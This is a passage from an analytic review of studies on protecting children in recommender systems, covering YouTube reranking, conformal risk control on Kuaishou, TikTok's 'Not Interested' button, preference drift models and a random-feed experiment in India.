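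There is little evidence on how many children this affects. *Age Matters* (2026), an analysis of app reviews, found 248 that discussed age verification, including repeated complaints that minors entered false ages when they signed up. Some users complained instead that an app had miscalculated their age or locked their account by mistake. Reviews show that these failures happen but not how often, because people mostly write reviews when something has annoyed them.

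Labels can also be wrong in both directions, causing filters to hide suitable items or let unsuitable ones through. According to *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), keyword lists and fixed rules often produce massive numbers of false positives because they ignore context. For example, a filter that blocks the word "suicide" would hide a video about a helpline. The classifier that de Water trained on YouTube metadata had the opposite problem. On 459 new videos, it correctly identified 37% of the disturbing ones and none of the restricted ones (those with mature themes meant for older viewers), so a filter relying on it would let many of both through.

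### Reranking videos for young children

Reranking moves unsuitable items down the list instead of removing them. This suits young children in one respect, because they tend to choose from the top of a list. De Water tested reranking on 355 lists of related videos that YouTube suggested, aiming to put videos for children aged 1 to 5 first and disturbing ones last.

The classifier gave each video a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. De Water then multiplied the confidence by a fixed value for the label:

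score = value of the label × confidence

The values were +2 for suitable, +1 for irrelevant but harmless, −1 for restricted and −2 for disturbing. Two other methods estimated the most likely label from the training data, one using only the video's YouTube category and the other only its number of views. De Water also combined the three methods, for example by adding their scores.

| First video on the list | YouTube's order | Classifier | Category | Combined scores |
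|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 14% | 59% | 58% | 62% |
| Irrelevant but harmless | 3% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Restricted or disturbing | 9% | 27% | 31% | 28% |

The thesis emphasises the rise from 14% to 62%, but inappropriate videos also came first about three times as often as before. The disturbing ones among them rose from 1% to 8–11%.

One cause is that the classifier makes confident mistakes. If it labels a disturbing video "suitable" with a confidence of 0.9, the video scores 1.8. A suitable video that it labels correctly with a confidence of 0.6 scores 1.2 and ranks below the disturbing one. Disturbing videos are particularly likely to cause this error because their makers imitate children's programmes.

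Missing labels explain much more of the change. Most lists had 10 or 30 videos, but typically only two or three were in the labelled dataset. De Water gave the unlabelled videos a score of zero, so any labelled video that the system rated appropriate moved ahead of them. In YouTube's order, about 74% of the lists began with an unlabelled video. After reranking, almost none did, which raised the figures for both suitable and inappropriate videos.

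A fairer comparison leaves out lists that began with an unlabelled video. The first video was suitable in about 54% of the remaining lists in YouTube's order and 62% with the combined scores, while the inappropriate share fell from about 35% to 28%. These improvements are much smaller and could easily be due to chance, since only about 90 of the original lists began with a labelled video. De Water could have isolated the value of the predictions by also testing a method that moved the labelled videos to the top in random order.

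De Water proposes adding a filter before reranking to remove videos that the classifier labels inappropriate with high confidence. This would help with harmful videos that the classifier labels correctly, but not with those it labels as children's programmes with high confidence.

Language models can rerank recommendations without special training. Oak and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick the more harmful item in each pair from a list, then moved the items picked most often to the bottom. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, so this would take a lot of computation for a live feed. In lists where 10% of the items were harmful, they report that the harmless share of the first five rose from 70.5% to 90.5%. But if the original order was random, about 90% of the first five should have been harmless before any reranking. The starting figure doesn't fit the described set-up, so the size of the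 improvement is unclear.

Even perfect reranking only helps people who stop before the end of the list, because it moves harmful videos later without removing them. A child who watches all 20 videos still sees every harmful one.

### Setting a limit on flagged videos

Filters and reranking usually come with no guarantee about how much unwanted material will remain. De Toni and colleagues, who analysed reports on the Chinese platform Kuaishou, developed a method that provides one. It works with any existing recommender and uses conformal risk control, a statistical technique for choosing a setting that keeps an average error below a stated limit.

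The risk here is the share of a user's list that the user has flagged as unwanted. Someone first chooses a limit α, such as 2%. The method then needs a calibration set, which consists of recorded users and their flags that the recommender did not see in training. For each possible threshold λ (here a cut-off score, not the weight used earlier), it drops all videos that score below λ for a user and calculates the flagged share of what remains. R̂(λ) is the average of these shares over the n users in the calibration set. The method chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

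[n / (n + 1)] × R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The left side is what the average would be if the calibration set had one more user whose whole list was flagged. This allows for the next user being much worse off than the recorded ones.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 users and the limit is 2%.

| Threshold λ | Average flagged share | Left side of the rule | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
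| 0 | 4.00% | 4.10% | No |
| 0.2 | 2.50% | 2.60% | No |
| 0.4 | 1.95% | 2.05% | No |
| 0.5 | 1.60% | 1.70% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.90% | 1.00% | Yes |

The method selects 0.5 rather than 0.4. The average at 0.4 is below 2%, but the margin is too small. With only 99 users, the extra term would be one percentage point, and the method would select 0.7.

The extra term matters because real flags are rare. Guaranteeing a flagged share of at most 0.05% would require a calibration set of at least 1,999 users, even if none of them had flagged anything.

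### Why removal shortens the list

Suppose the recommender gives the 14-year-old five videos with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and the teenager would flag the fourth. A threshold of 0.5 removes the fourth video and the harmless fifth one. If four videos the teenager liked were held out for the test, and three of them were in positions 1, 3 and 5, the filter lowers recall from 0.75 to 0.50 and nDCG from 0.74 to 0.59.

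The problem gets worse if the recommender is wrong about what the user wants. The basic version scores videos by predicted relevance, so a video the user hates may have the highest score on the list. A threshold high enough to remove it then removes everything else too. The method also allows a score that estimates how unlikely the user is to flag each video, which would be a more natural choice.

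De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. In the example, two such videos would bring the list back to five. People occasionally flag a video only on the second viewing, so the method reuses a video only if the user watched more than a set proportion of it the first time. Requiring any watch time above zero kept the risk within the limit, but using all unflagged videos exceeded it. Stricter requirements left fewer replacements, so the lists became shorter again.

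The guarantee requires that a stricter threshold never increases the risk, but the flagged share can rise when a threshold removes harmless items. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 would remove only the fifth video, raising the flagged share from one in five to one in four. De Toni and colleagues mention a standard fix, which gives each threshold the highest risk found at any stricter one.

The test covered 5,657 Kuaishou users, with lists of 20 videos, and was repeated ten times. With every recommender, the method reduced flagged videos at least as much as the target required. Removing items often went further than necessary and sharply lowered nDCG. Replacing them lowered nDCG less, but recall fell with both because some new videos that people would have liked disappeared. To eliminate flagged videos entirely, the method had to remove or replace every item.

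The nDCG result for replacement may be unreliable because the experiment ranked repeated videos by how long the user had watched them the first time. Someone who watched a video to the end in April may not want it again in May.

Surprisingly, recommenders trained on both likes and flags had to replace more videos than those trained without flags. De Toni and colleagues suggest there were too few flags to learn from.

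### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2% limit applies to the average across users, so one teenager could receive a list with 40% flagged videos if enough other people received none. The method also sets a single threshold for everyone. People who flag a lot have a disproportionate influence on that threshold, so those who flag little may lose more videos than is necessary to keep their own lists within the limit. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user where there is enough data.

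A flagged video at the top of the list also adds as much to the measured risk as one at the bottom, though far more people will see it. The guarantee depends on future users resembling those in the calibration set and on what people find unwanted staying the same, which is doubtful for children as they grow.

For a content audit, the largest gap is that an unflagged video may still be harmful. If a 14-year-old watches a violent clip to the end, or a tenth dieting video in one evening, and doesn't flag it, the method can use that video as a "safe" replacement. An auditor should apply the written standard to the lists before and after the change, including the replacements, and not rely on the share of videos flagged, which the method was designed to reduce.

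### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

User controls rely on users to say what they don't want to see. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this on TikTok: skipping a video and pressing "Not Interested". They did not test TikTok's other controls, such as keyword filters and the option to refresh the feed.

A single account can't show what would have happened if its user had responded differently, so Kaplan and colleagues cloned their test accounts. They recorded the data that TikTok's phone app sent about the videos an account had watched, changed it to look as though it came from a new account, and sent it to TikTok again. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. The clones' feeds contained about the same share of cooking videos as the original's, and a much larger share than the feeds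 of three new accounts.

In the main experiment, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed. By then the topic made up 38% to 45% of the feed, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything. Clones of this account then rejected the topic in different ways. A preliminary test on cooking gave these results for the next 200 videos:

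| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The proper comparison for the clones that skipped is the clones that kept watching, because the cooking share fell for them too. Comparing the skippers only with the first stage would have exaggerated the effect of skipping.

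The button worked well in this test, but it had to be used repeatedly. A 4.75% share means each account saw nine or ten cooking videos and rejected them all. Users have to find the button in the "Share" menu or press and hold the video, so many may not know it exists.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran five experiments for each topic. After 200 videos of rejection, some clones started watching the topic again while others continued to reject it. If those that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic, the researchers counted this as a relapse.

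| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button usually removed more of the topic from the feed than skipping did, and its effect lasted longer. But in a third of the experiments, returning to the topic brought more of it back despite earlier presses of the button. This could be dangerous for someone recovering from a gambling problem who looks at gambling content again on one bad evening.

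It is less clear that the old interest still affected the feed, because any account that starts watching fitness videos will probably get more of them. To separate a relapse from ordinary personalisation, the researchers would need to compare these accounts with others that had no previous interest in fitness videos and began watching them at the same moment. The significance tests also treated videos in the same feed as independent, so the counts in the table are only a rough guide.

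The labelling may also have made the button look slightly better than it was. A language model decided from each video's text whether it was about the topic. The researchers counted only the videos it labelled as on topic, and the accounts testing the button pressed it only on those. When the researchers compared the labels with people's judgements, the model had missed about a fifth of the relevant cooking videos. The accounts testing the button never pressed it on videos the model missed, and the results don't count them. The accounts testing skipping were not affected in the same way, because they skipped every video whatever its label.

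These results and the European Commission's preliminary finding that the button stopped working after a while could both be true. Kaplan and colleagues tested accounts that consistently rejected one topic over a few hundred videos, and they stress that their results don't contradict people who found the button ineffective. A real teenager might be less consistent, pressing it three times and then pausing at the fourth video. Auditors should also check that the platform registered their program's button presses, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* warns that in some audits the recommender may not have taken such actions into account.

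### When every recommended item is safe

Even a filter that removes every harmful item may leave some harm for which the recommender is partly responsible. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, studied a recommender that never shows a harmful item. In their mathematical model, the user either picks one of the recommended items or ignores them and looks elsewhere, where harmful items are available:

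P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × (harmful share of what the user would pick elsewhere)

If users' tastes never change, the recommender can't affect what share of the items they find elsewhere is harmful. It can only reduce how often they look elsewhere, by recommending the safe items they are most likely to click. In this case, maximising clicks on safe recommendations also minimises harm.

Chee and colleagues show that this conclusion no longer holds once people's tastes move towards what they watch. Suppose a service can recommend either a dark thriller or a comedy to the 14-year-old. Both are suitable, but the thriller resembles the brutal horror films available on other sites. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the chance of a click stays the same.

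| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 80% | 70% |
| Harmful share of picks elsewhere, at first | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of harm, at first | 4% | 6% |
| Harmful share after months of similar films | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of harm after months | 10% | 3% |

The thriller is safer on the first evening but more harmful in the long run. An audit of the list would give both a perfect score throughout.

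The researchers also ran a simulation with tastes estimated from MovieLens ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parents' guide rated any aspect of it, such as violence or drug use, "severe". For action films, a recommender that assumed fixed tastes eventually had a 77.8% chance of a click and a 7.1% chance of harm. For a recommender that planned for changing tastes, the chances were 81.0% and 5.5%. This second recommender did better on both measures in all five genres tested, so accuracy and safety don't always conflict. Random recommendations did worst, with a 16.2% chance of harm for action films, because users ignored them more often and looked elsewhere.

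The simulation is a reason to look for such harm in real recommenders, but it doesn't show that any of them cause it or how large it would be. Chee and colleagues chose how strongly each film would change a user's tastes instead of measuring it, and each genre had only 100 films and 100 simulated users.

### Following people beyond the list

A large experiment in India suggests that tastes may be more stable than this model assumes, but it also found effects that an audit of the feed alone would miss. Working with a platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*) replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts, while another 6 million kept their usual feeds. Kalra measured exposure to "toxic" posts, here meaning political posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.

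Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts than people with ordinary feeds, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. People with ordinary feeds viewed 247 posts on average, 19 of them toxic. Those with random feeds viewed 35 fewer posts, so the toxic share of what they saw fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5%. Roughly half of the reduction in toxic posts came from people viewing less.

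The average also combined opposite effects. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, 38 a month, saw 49% fewer. Those who had seen the fewest saw more, rising from 10 a month to 13, because their personalised feeds had been keeping such posts away. Turning off personalisation would therefore be a poor way to protect a child whose feed already contains few toxic posts.

The users who had seen the most toxic posts cut their use the most, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. People with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and their political attitudes did not differ measurably from those of other users. Kalra concludes that people's behaviour mostly reflects existing tastes. But a month is a short time for tastes to change, and the result for political posts may not apply to a teenager who watches dieting videos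 for years.

An auditor can't use test accounts to settle this question, because a script determines their preferences. A study would have to randomly assign real users to have the remedy or not, and record what they search for and watch, both on the platform and on other services. It must also keep following users who leave the platform, or a remedy that drives the most exposed teenagers to a worse app will look like a success.
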